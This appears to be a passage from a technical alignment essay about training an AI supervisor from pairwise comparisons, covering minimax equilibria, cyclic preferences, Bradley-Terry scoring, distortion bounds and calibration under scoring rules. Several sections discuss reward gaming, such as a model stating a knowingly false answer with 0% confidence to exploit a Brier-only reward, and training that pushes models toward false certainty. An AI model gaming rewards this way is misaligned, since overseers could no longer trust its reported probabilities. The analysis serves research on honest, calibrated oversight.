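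The essay adds a reason to prefer comparisons to ratings. To reward small improvements, a judge would have to spread her ratings over the whole scale while keeping them consistent from one action to the next, and Christiano thought these demands conflict. He proposed asking her instead to compare two actions by giving a number C(*a*, *a*′) between −1 and 1, which is positive when *a* is better and changes sign when the actions are swapped. If she prefers *a* with probability *p*, and C is 1 when she prefers *a* and −1 when she prefers *a*′, its average value is 2*p* − 1.

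To train a supervisor this way, a developer draws two answers from the current model, has the judge compare them, and changes the weights so that the first answer would do better against the second. They hold the second answer fixed and take the gradient through the first argument of C only, which moves the model towards answers that beat the ones it writes now. A gradient through both arguments would be zero, because when both answers come from the same model, C averages zero whatever the weights are. Since one model supplies both answers, training doesn't need a second network.

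If the comparisons come from scores, so that C(*a*, *a*′) = V(*a*) − V(*a*′), this is just a way of maximising V. If they don't, Christiano treats C as the payoff in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. He says that training will reach the game's minimax equilibrium, if it converges at all. The equilibrium is the mixture of answers that does best against the strongest reply:

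$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; a'\sim\pi'}\big[C(a,a')\big]$$

Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than a draw. The equilibrium mixture therefore wins at least half the time against any answer, counting ties as half a win.

Christiano called this "really the only possibly-sensible solution", though he added that it might still not be sensible. He argued that no alternative reliably outperforms an answer in the mixture. If *x* is an answer in the mixture and *y* is any alternative, *x* does better than *y* against some plausible third answer. He was content with this for most purposes, even if the judge records only the winner and not the margin.

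Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed the same target for problems such as choosing between rankings of web search results. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other, but they cite evidence that there is regularly no such option in practice. A mixture that at least ties with every option always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so they named it the von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner is that option alone, so a developer loses nothing in that case by adopting the minimax target.

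### A cycle worked through

Suppose the supervisor can give three answers about the shielding. Judges prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The payoffs 2*p* − 1 are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| **B** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

At the equilibrium, the mixture's expected score against each answer is zero. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weights on A, B and C. Against A, the expected score is −0.6*b* + 0.2*c*, which is zero if *c* = 3*b*. Against B, it is 0.6*a* − 0.4*c*, which is then zero if *a* = 2*b*. So *a* : *b* : *c* = 2 : 1 : 3, and the supervisor gives A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half.

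Each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so improving an answer can make the supervisor give it less often. If A improves so that it beats B every time, its payoff against B rises from 0.6 to 1, and the new weights for A, B and C are 1/4, 1/8 and 5/8. A's weight falls because C beats A, and the equilibrium strategy must not lose on average to an opponent who plays A. This makes sense in a game, but it is hard to defend as a rule for telling someone what will happen to her shielding.

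Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the same judgements gives a different result. If each pair comes up equally often, the scores with the lowest loss are 0.41 for A and 0 for both B and C. The fitted model predicts that A beats each of the others 60% of the time, which is A's average win rate. A supervisor trained to maximise this score, with only a weak penalty for moving away from its starting model, will nearly always answer A, even though judges prefer C to A 60% of the time.

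A stronger penalty doesn't produce the equilibrium either. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, B and C stay equally likely however strong the penalty is, because their scores are equal. In the equilibrium, C is three times as likely as B. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that such cases exist both for training on a reward model and for direct preference optimisation.

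The scores also depend on how often the judges see each pair. If they see A and C together four times as often as each of the other two pairs, the best-fitting scores become 0.27 for C, 0.13 for A and 0 for B. C is now first, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. C overtakes A once the two are compared 2.5 times as often as the other pairs. This could easily happen by accident. If the developer draws both answers from a supervisor that already gives A and C four-ninths of the time each, and B one-ninth, A and C will be compared four times as often as each of the other pairs.

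Dudík and colleagues point out that adding near-duplicates of an option can also change which option has the best average win rate. Add two paraphrases of C to the example and compare all pairs equally often. B now wins 57.5% of its comparisons on average, A wins 50% and each version of C wins 47.5%, so B comes first although it loses to A 80% of the time. The equilibrium only splits C's half of the probability among its three versions. Language models constantly produce paraphrases, so this is a practical advantage of the minimax target.

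In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model instead of using scores. The model reads both answers and predicts which one a randomly chosen person would prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for A against C does not depend on how often that pair came up, but with limited data the predictions will be less accurate on rare pairs. Munos and colleagues then look for the equilibrium of the game that these predictions define.

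The equilibrium doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, but it still depends on which answers are included. If B is left out, the supervisor should always answer C, because C beats A. Adding B, which loses heavily to A, gives A a third of the weight. The choice of alternatives, which Christiano's 2022 definition left open, is therefore part of the objective.

### The latest version and the average

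Training may not meet Christiano's condition "if they converge". If a supervisor gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, then against this mixture C scores 0.16 on average, A scores 0.02 and B scores −0.52, so training makes C more common. Once C dominates, B does best, and once B dominates, A does best. The supervisor can cycle through the three answers indefinitely, so its final behavior depends on when developers stop training.

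The average over training behaves much better. In the method that Swamy and colleagues propose, the model writes several outputs, a judge compares them in pairs, and each output's reward is its win rate against the others. They prove that if the learning algorithm has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, the average of all the model's versions approaches the minimax equilibrium. In one test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot on a cyclic preference, in which each final position loses to positions a little further around a circle. The robot's final position kept moving around the circle during training. Individual versions of the robot went to particular places, but their average covered all directions, as the equilibrium requires.

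To use that average, a developer would have to keep many old versions of the supervisor and pick one at random for each question. The practical form of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns only the version that does best on validation data, and the theorem about averages does not cover that single version.

Munos and colleagues get the latest version to converge by changing the game. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

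$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *P* is the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′, and β again sets the size of the penalty. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the supervisor against a blend of itself and the starting model. After *T* steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest version of the supervisor is at most 8/(β²(*T* + 1)). With β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 1 after 800 steps and below 0.01 after 80,000. The proof assumes a model that stores a separate probability for every answer, so it can guide how a language model is trained but doesn't guarantee the result.

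The penalty also changes the equilibrium that training aims at. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the new equilibrium gives A about 44% of the time and C about 37%. An opponent who always answered A would beat this mixture only 52% of the time, so the mixture gives up little in win rate. But the supervisor's most common answer has changed from C to A because of a setting unrelated to the shielding. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution of the penalised game as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players favour better options but don't always choose them.

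Later papers try to relax the requirements for convergence. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that plain self-play on the penalised game converges in its latest version if the penalty meets a stability condition, and warns that training may be unstable otherwise. The paper's own method doesn't need this condition. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) removes the penalty altogether. It shows that if some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability, an "optimistic" update rule brings the latest version to the original equilibrium, and does so quickly after an initial phase. The three-answer example meets that requirement, but it would not if we added "the room will be hotter than the sun", which loses to every other answer and so gets zero probability, and a language model can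 write any number of answers like that.

Christiano's condition now has a reasonable answer in theory, though usually for a slightly different game. A supervisor has a further problem that better algorithms won't solve. An acting model can safely pick at random among equally defensible actions. But if A, B and C are conflicting accounts of what the beam will do, a judge who asks the supervisor once gets one of them, with no sign that the others exist. If the supervisor answers "the shielding will fail" one time in six, she can't learn from a single answer that the chance of failure is one in six.

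### How often judges contradict themselves

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are, and there is little evidence about that. Swamy and colleagues cite 1969 psychological work by Amos Tversky for the claim that a person's choices can be intransitive, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For groups, they cite a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. The cycles in their own experiments come from simulated preferences. According to Munos and colleagues, whether individuals have such preferences at all is a long-running research question. Neither paper establishes how often a person comparing AI answers would choose in a cycle.

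Munos and colleagues provide some data on a model judge. They trained models to summarise text by several methods and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the summaries in pairs. Three of the models formed a cycle. An averaged model from one of their Nash methods beat the ordinary reward-trained model 51.0% of the time, the reward-trained model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, and the self-play model beat the averaged model 51.2% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise. The figures are also averages over many texts, so they give little evidence of how consistently PaLM 2 compares three summaries of the same text.

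If single judges seldom choose in circles, most of their inconsistency is probably ordinary error, which gives fitting scores an advantage because it averages errors out. Swamy and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing some judgements in simulated control tasks. Their method, which has no reward model, did about as well as the reward-model method in some tasks and noticeably worse in others.

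Cycles can also appear when every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The win rates can sometimes show that disagreement between judges is not the whole explanation. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If everyone has a consistent ranking and reports it correctly, the win rates for the three verdicts can't add up to more than 200%. In the worked example they add up to 210%, so at least 10% of the judges would have given all three verdicts if they had compared all three pairs. Some of them may have made a mistake. If the total is 200% or less, disagreement between judges could explain it, but so could judges who are individually inconsistent.

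### Disagreement between judges

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what a Bradley-Terry fit does when judges differ. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the judge is, which instructions she had, and her momentary errors. The reward model can't distinguish these, because one person wavering and two people disagreeing can produce the same data.

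They prove that if judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the others. That is why A came first in the worked example. Borda count is an old voting rule, so a developer who fits one set of scores to the judges' pooled comparisons is in effect holding an election. Judges also have a reason to vote tactically. A judge who wants A to win can vote against its main rival in every pair, even when she thinks the rival is better.

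A vote also doesn't measure how much each person cares. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, which badly hurts the students who needed to know about it and barely helps the majority.

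Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. They suppose that each person gets a value between 0 and 1 from each answer and chooses between two answers by a Bradley-Terry model of her own. The probability that she picks the first is σ(κ(*u* − *u*′)), where *u* and *u*′ are the two values and κ measures how closely her choices follow them. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value it actually delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

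$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

even with unlimited people. If someone picks her least favourite answer over her favourite 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

An example shows where this limit comes from. Suppose 2.3% of people get a value of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, and the votes on every pair split 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but it can't be identified from the votes. The limit gets worse as κ rises, because people who choose more reliably reveal less about how strongly they feel.

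Gölz and colleagues prove that the minimax equilibrium achieves this limit exactly, regardless of how developers sample the pairs or how close they keep the supervisor to its starting model. So no method that uses only comparisons has a better worst case when the aim is a high average value. This supports Christiano's claim better than his own argument did. For Bradley-Terry scores with no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, Gölz and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, the square of the same expression, or about 5.5 in the example.

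With such a limit, the result for scores can be far worse, again because of the choice of alternatives. Suppose most comparisons pit answers *a* and *b* against a popular third answer, *c*, which the starting model almost never writes and can't learn to write within the limit. The scores of *a* and *b* then mostly reflect how each does against *c*. A tiny minority who love *b* can raise its score above that of *a*, so the trained model writes *b* even though *a* is worth far more on average. Here, the distortion grows exponentially with κ. If developers choose the two answers in a correlated way, it can grow without bound. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the alternatives come from the starting model itself, as is common in practice.

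The minimax guarantee covers the average over everyone, so particular groups can still be badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, address this by giving different groups different mixtures. Their algorithm learns from one comparison per person and achieves the same worst-case limit for every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison. The worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under the ordinary minimax method.

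That works for coffee because people who like different coffees can all be right about what they like. But when a supervisor answers a consequence question, the judges can be wrong. If half of them prefer the answer that the shielding will hold and half prefer the answer that it will fail, one half is mistaken, and telling each group what it prefers would be worse than giving no answer. Distortion measures how well a method satisfies people on average, so when they disagree about a fact, low distortion doesn't mean the answer is true.

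### Asking the judge to resolve the conflict

Methods based on scores or equilibria both take the conflicting judgements as given and compute the best compromise between them. For a consequence question, a conflict is also a sign that something has gone wrong, which the judge may be able to identify. If she sees her three choices side by side, she may find that she misread one answer. Or she may notice that she preferred A to B because A gave a figure, B to C because B explained its calculation, and C to A because C mentioned the magnets. She can then decide which of these matters, or divide the question so that each comparison concerns one thing. If she still can't choose, she can mark the pair as one she can't compare, which is more useful than a confident choice that contradicts two others.

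In the worked example, we can't tell from the percentages which judgement is mistaken. The 60% preference for C over A is the narrowest, and reversing it would make A the winner outright, but the 80% who prefer A to B may all have fallen for the same bad argument. The judges should therefore look at all three pairs again.

Checking for conflicts takes time. The WebGPT contractors needed about ten minutes per comparison, so comparing three answers in every pair would take half an hour, and ten answers would take seven and a half hours. Developers would have to choose which questions to check. One way to choose is to train the reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. They tested this on data that mixed comparisons from judges told to prefer helpful answers with comparisons from judges told to prefer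 harmless ones. The model identified the conflict without being told which instructions had applied. A wide range for an answer about shielding could prompt someone to go back to the judges, although it would not show who was right.

A judge may also realise that her latest choice is right and several earlier ones were wrong after the supervisor has already learned from them. If the developers stored the comparisons, they can correct them, refit the reward model and retrain the supervisor from an earlier version, but this takes a lot of compute for a large model. If the supervisor learned directly from each verdict as it came in, they can retrain it only if they kept both the verdicts and the old weights. Collecting comparisons in batches and checking them for conflicts before training takes less compute.

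A judge who has to be consistent may also change whichever comparison is easiest to change. Her ranking would then be consistent but no more accurate than the cycle, and the developers would lose the evidence that she was unsure. Asking for her reasons along with the correction makes this easier to spot.

When judges disagree with each other, each can read the others' reasons. If one judge expects the shielding to hold because she used a different figure for the beam's energy, they can look the figure up. If they agree about what will happen but one cares more about the cost of a shutdown, asking more about the shielding won't settle the disagreement. In Christiano's design, that kind of disagreement should affect the reward the judges give the action, but not the supervisor's account of its consequences.

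## Do comparisons reward honest probabilities?

When Alfour asked about calibration in *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, Christiano's answer relied on gradient descent to correct over- and underconfidence. Gradient descent does this only for some loss functions, and some natural ways of using comparisons reward overconfidence instead. Christiano's sample answer gives a 30% chance that the temperature falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same. Both results are consistent with that answer, so checking the temperature once can't show whether the probabilities were good.

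Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated probability and, for each group, find the gap between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. A supervisor that always says 90% and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30.

A supervisor's probabilities need to be informative as well as calibrated. If 70% of machines leave the temperature unchanged, a supervisor that answers "70%" for every machine is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the judge tell which machines those are.

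### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts by Glenn Brier. Let *y* be the stated probability that the temperature stays the same, and let *x* be 1 if it does and 0 if it falls. The Brier score is (*y* − *x*)², and lower is better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

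$$p(1-y)^2 + (1-p)y^2 = p(1-p) + (y-p)^2$$

The supervisor can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *y* = *p*. With *p* = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an answer of 0.7 and 0.30 for an answer of 1.0. If the Brier score is the supervisor's loss, Christiano's reply is correct, because the expected loss falls as the answer approaches 0.7 from either side.

Similar-looking losses don't have this property. The plain distance between *y* and *x* averages 0.42 for an answer of 0.7 but only 0.30 for an answer of 1.0, so it rewards false certainty. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same flaw here as it did for generative reward models. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for choosing between options, notes that such a reward trains the answer but not the probability.

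### Counting wins

Suppose the judge waits, reads the thermometer, and picks whichever of two answers has the better Brier score. If the temperature stays the same 70% of the time, an answer that gives this outcome a probability of 1.0 wins 70% of its comparisons against an answer of 0.7, although it is the worse forecast.

| Answer | Expected Brier score | Wins against 0.7 | Average margin over 0.7 |
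|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 30% | −0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | – | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 70% | −0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 70% | −0.09 |

In any pair, the higher number wins whenever the temperature stays the same. An answer of 1.0 beats every other answer 70% of the time, so it is a Condorcet winner, and the minimax equilibrium is to always give it. Bradley-Terry scores also put it first if judges compare all pairs equally often. The comparisons contain no cycles or mistakes, yet both methods train the supervisor to claim certainty. They would do the same if the true probability were 51%, so the judge could no longer tell from the answer whether an outcome was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not.

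Forecasting contests with a single prize have the same problem. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance. Claiming more than 90% would raise that to 80%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of choosing a winner makes honesty strictly the best policy.

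The remedy is to keep the margin. An answer of 1.0 beats 0.7 by 0.09 if the temperature stays the same and loses by 0.51 if it falls, so on average it loses by 0.09. For any fixed alternative *y*′, the expected margin is

$$(y'-p)^2 - (y-p)^2$$

which is highest at *y* = *p*. The alternative affects the size of the margin but not which answer is best, so the developer's choice of alternatives matters much less here than it did for cyclic preferences. Christiano's early essay treated the margin as optional for most purposes, but for probabilities it is essential, and someone has to calculate it from the outcome instead of asking the judge how much better an answer feels.

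A developer whose software accepts only winners and losers can use a lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed. Each of two forecasters starts with a 50% chance of winning, and half the difference between their scores is added to the better-scoring forecaster's chance and subtracted from the other's. An answer of 1.0 then beats 0.7 with a probability of 54.5% if the temperature stays the same and 24.5% if it falls, or 45.5% overall. An honest answer again has the best chance of winning, but the lottery adds a lot of noise. The developer would need about 470 independent comparisons to show at the usual 5% level that 1.0 is the worse answer, against about 36 using the margins directly. Some of this noise is unavoidable. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove under mild conditions that no other contest that rewards honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more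 often without sometimes favouring the less accurate one.

Comparing answers in batches also helps. Suppose ten machines each have a 70% chance of leaving the temperature unchanged, and two supervisors each give one probability to use for each of the ten. The supervisor whose number is closer to the share of rooms that stayed the same gets the better total score, so 1.0 now beats 0.7 only 15% of the time. This requires the outcomes to be independent. If all ten machines contain the same faulty part, ten readings may provide little more information than one.

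### A test on prediction markets

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two fairly small language models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, by counting wins of this kind. They used 12,100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The models read news summaries and wrote two forecasts for each training question. Once the outcome was known, the forecast closer to it became the preferred answer for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

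Training by counting wins can apparently produce better forecasts. On 2,300 later questions, it improved the average Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek-R1. Copies trained on randomised outcomes scored 0.214 and 0.212, respectively, so most of the improvement came from learning which forecasts had been closer to the outcome.

But the forecasts also became more extreme, as expected from the argument about counting wins. The share of DeepSeek-R1's forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05, meaning they were within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, rose from 23% to 33%. The share with a score above 0.5, meaning the model gave the wrong outcome a chance of more than 70%, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4 changed in the same way. More extreme forecasts help a model that starts out too cautious, and both models started with Brier scores not far from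 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The results don't show whether training stopped before the models became overconfident, because Turtel and colleagues report no measure of calibration.

They note that the Brier score discourages overconfidence by squaring large errors. This is true of their test but not of their training, which depends only on which of two forecasts is closer to the outcome, and squaring the errors never changes that.

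### Comparing before the outcome

The judge will usually have to compare the answers before anyone switches the machine on, when she has only her own belief, *q*, about the chance that the temperature stays the same. She therefore expects an answer *y* to have a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*y* − *q*)², so she prefers whichever answer is closer to *q*. If she thinks the chance is 40% and the supervisor's evidence points to 70%, she will always prefer an answer of 0.4 to an honest 0.7. Margins don't help, because she has to calculate them from the same belief.

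Gradient descent will still adjust the supervisor's confidence, but towards the judge's belief. The supervisor will be calibrated if the judge is, but even then its answers may leave out information it has. Suppose the judge knows only that 70% of such machines leave the temperature unchanged, while the supervisor has sensor readings showing that this one is faulty. She will prefer the answer "70%", which will be perfectly calibrated over many machines.

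With several judges, the target depends on how developers combine their choices. If three judges believe the chance is 20%, 60% and 70%, the middle belief, 60%, wins a majority against every other answer. Averaging their margins instead favours the mean, 50%. Both can be far from the truth. In Christiano's design, the judge also questions the supervisor before comparing answers, which may move her belief towards the evidence or towards an answer shaped to please her.

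In practice, preference training may not even reward a supervisor for matching the judge's belief. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tend to favour responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. A supervisor trained with such a reward model would learn to state high confidence even if the human judges were only moderately confident.

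### Confidence after preference training

Researchers have measured two kinds of confidence in language models, and preference training can distort both. One is the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer, and the other is the probability it writes out, like the supervisor's "70%".

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) examined the first kind in a model trained on human preferences to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but a single adjustment, called a temperature, largely fixed them on several tests. It divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant, here 2.5, then converts them back and rescales them to add up to one. With two options, a 90% probability becomes 71%. The adjustment can work only if the model still gives higher probabilities to the answers more likely to be right. A supervisor trained by counting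 wins until it always gives 1.0 would have lost that ordering, and no later adjustment could restore it. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature can't repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after preference training. The model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%, so its knowledge seems to have stayed about the same, but its calibration got worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that such training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. The 2026 paper also cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. That would matter for a supervisor that helps assess its own answers.

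Leng and colleagues studied the second kind and found that preference training also leads models to state overconfident numbers. They tried two remedies. One changed how the reward model learns, and the other adjusted each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error, and the models performed about as well as before.

DPO has a similar weakness, according to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). Nothing in its loss stops the preferred answer from becoming relatively more likely even after the model's probability matches how often the answer is right. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model correctly flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO. After DPO, two versions trained on different kinds of reasoning flagged only 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs, although DPO had made the model more accurate. The paper suggests several possible causes, including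 that training on answers marked as correct raised the model's confidence in general, but it did not separate their effects.

### Training on a scoring rule

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, dispensed with preferences and rewarded calibration directly. Their model answers a question, reasons about how sure it is, and states a confidence *c* that its answer is correct. The reward is

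$$R = x - (c - x)^2$$

where *x* is now 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other datasets |
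|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

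The extra reward for correctness matters because this model chooses its own answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *c* = *p*, the Brier term averages −*p*(1 − *p*). An answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore averages −0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets zero, the highest possible score. Adding the reward for correctness changes the average to *p*², so the answer most likely to be right scores best. The Brier score alone is enough for a yes-or-no question about the temperature, because the supervisor can't choose which claim it assigns a probability to. Without the reward for correctness, the supervisor might answer an open question from the judge, such as what will happen to the shielding, with a claim it knows to be false and a stated probability of 0%.

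*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations avoid this. The Brier term is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. At twice the weight, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is unsafe at any weight because its penalty has no limit. Tan and colleagues also found that models sometimes exploit unsafe rewards on real datasets.

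They also describe safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives *c*, the stated probability, for a correct answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 70%, claiming 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and claiming 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas under the Brier score either claim lowers it by 0.04. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. Such a reward could suit a supervisor whose overconfidence about the shielding is more dangerous than its underconfidence.

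*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects Damani and colleagues' reward to decisions. Suppose a judge acts on an answer only if its stated confidence is at least a threshold *t*. When she acts, she gains 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses *t* if it is wrong. The reward is exactly twice her average gain over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so developers can use it without knowing which threshold she will use. Other successors include *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which trains models to reason about a distribution of answers.

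### How the algorithm can undo a proper score

Even with a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can bring back the problem with counting wins. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the results by the standard deviation of the rewards. Only the division causes the problem.

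Suppose the temperature has a 70% chance of staying the same and a 30% chance of falling, and all the supervisor's answers are close to 0.7. Raising the stated probability by 0.01 improves the Brier score by about 0.006 if the temperature stays the same and worsens it by about 0.014 if it falls. Weighted by their chances, these effects cancel, and the supervisor stays at 0.7. But the spread of rewards within the group is larger in the same proportion when the temperature falls, so dividing the rewards by that spread makes the two effects equal in size. Because the temperature stays the same more often than it falls, training then pushes the stated probability above 0.7, as it does when judges count wins.

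In Bereket and Leskovec's simulations, models trained with GRPO gave the highest probability allowed whenever the true one was above a half, and the lowest whenever it was below. The ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained a language model on real experimental results to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in cells. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, but accuracy was 67% with it and 68% without, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. These experiments used the logarithmic score, but they found the same bias when they analysed the Brier score. Damani and colleagues used a modified version of GRPO.

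### Outcomes that someone can check

All these scoring methods need a known outcome. Damani and colleagues compared answers with stored correct ones, Bereket and Leskovec had the results of past experiments, and Turtel and colleagues excluded questions whose outcome was ambiguous. To score the supervisor's forecast, someone has to switch the machine on, wait and take a reading, so forecasts about actions that nobody takes never get a score. The question also has to specify in advance what counts as a fall in temperature.

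Training a supervisor to give honest probabilities for rare events is difficult even when someone records every outcome. If a magnet has a 1% chance of failing and the supervisor gives 0.1%, its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.000081. The true probability still gets the best expected score, but the incentive to give it is tiny, and most batches of training data will contain few failures or none. The logarithmic score penalises the same mistake about 170 times as much, but it also gives very large penalties when an event happens after the supervisor gave it a probability near zero.

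Developers could train the supervisor on questions with known outcomes and hope that its calibration carries over to other questions. Damani and colleagues' results on other datasets give this some support, since average ECE fell from 0.40 before training to 0.21. But an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, and those were ordinary test questions with known answers. Alfour asked how anyone could know that AI assistants were well calibrated about dangerous plans that nobody had carried out. Christiano agreed that no AI would have practical experience of world-destroying plans, but said he was concerned about whether an AI would deliberately try to disempower people, not whether it was calibrated about such plans. The judge still needs a reason to trust the supervisor's probabilities when she decides whether to approve such a plan, and calibration on questions with known answers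 is only indirect evidence.

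## What is the right answer to a question about an action's reward?

Scoring a forecast requires a fact to compare it with. If the supervisor gives a 70% chance that the room stays at the same temperature, a person can turn on the machine and read the thermometer. But no instrument can check the supervisor's claim that turning on the machine deserves a reward of 0.9. The judge will enter a number, but she may do so in a hurry or after hearing the supervisor's claim, and she might enter a different one after a week of thought.

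### Four questions about one action

Suppose the acting model proposes running the accelerator at full power. The judge could ask the supervisor at least four questions about the run.

| Question | What makes an answer right | Who can check it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen to the shielding? | What the shielding does | Anyone with a radiation meter, after the run, if the run goes ahead |
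| What reward will the judge give the run? | The number she enters | Anyone who reads the training log, as soon as she enters it |
| How good would the judge find the run on reflection? | The verdict she would reach after thinking for as long as she needed | Nobody directly, though a longer review gives an approximation |
| Is full power better than half power? | Depends on what "better" means | The judge can state a preference at once, but nobody sees both runs |

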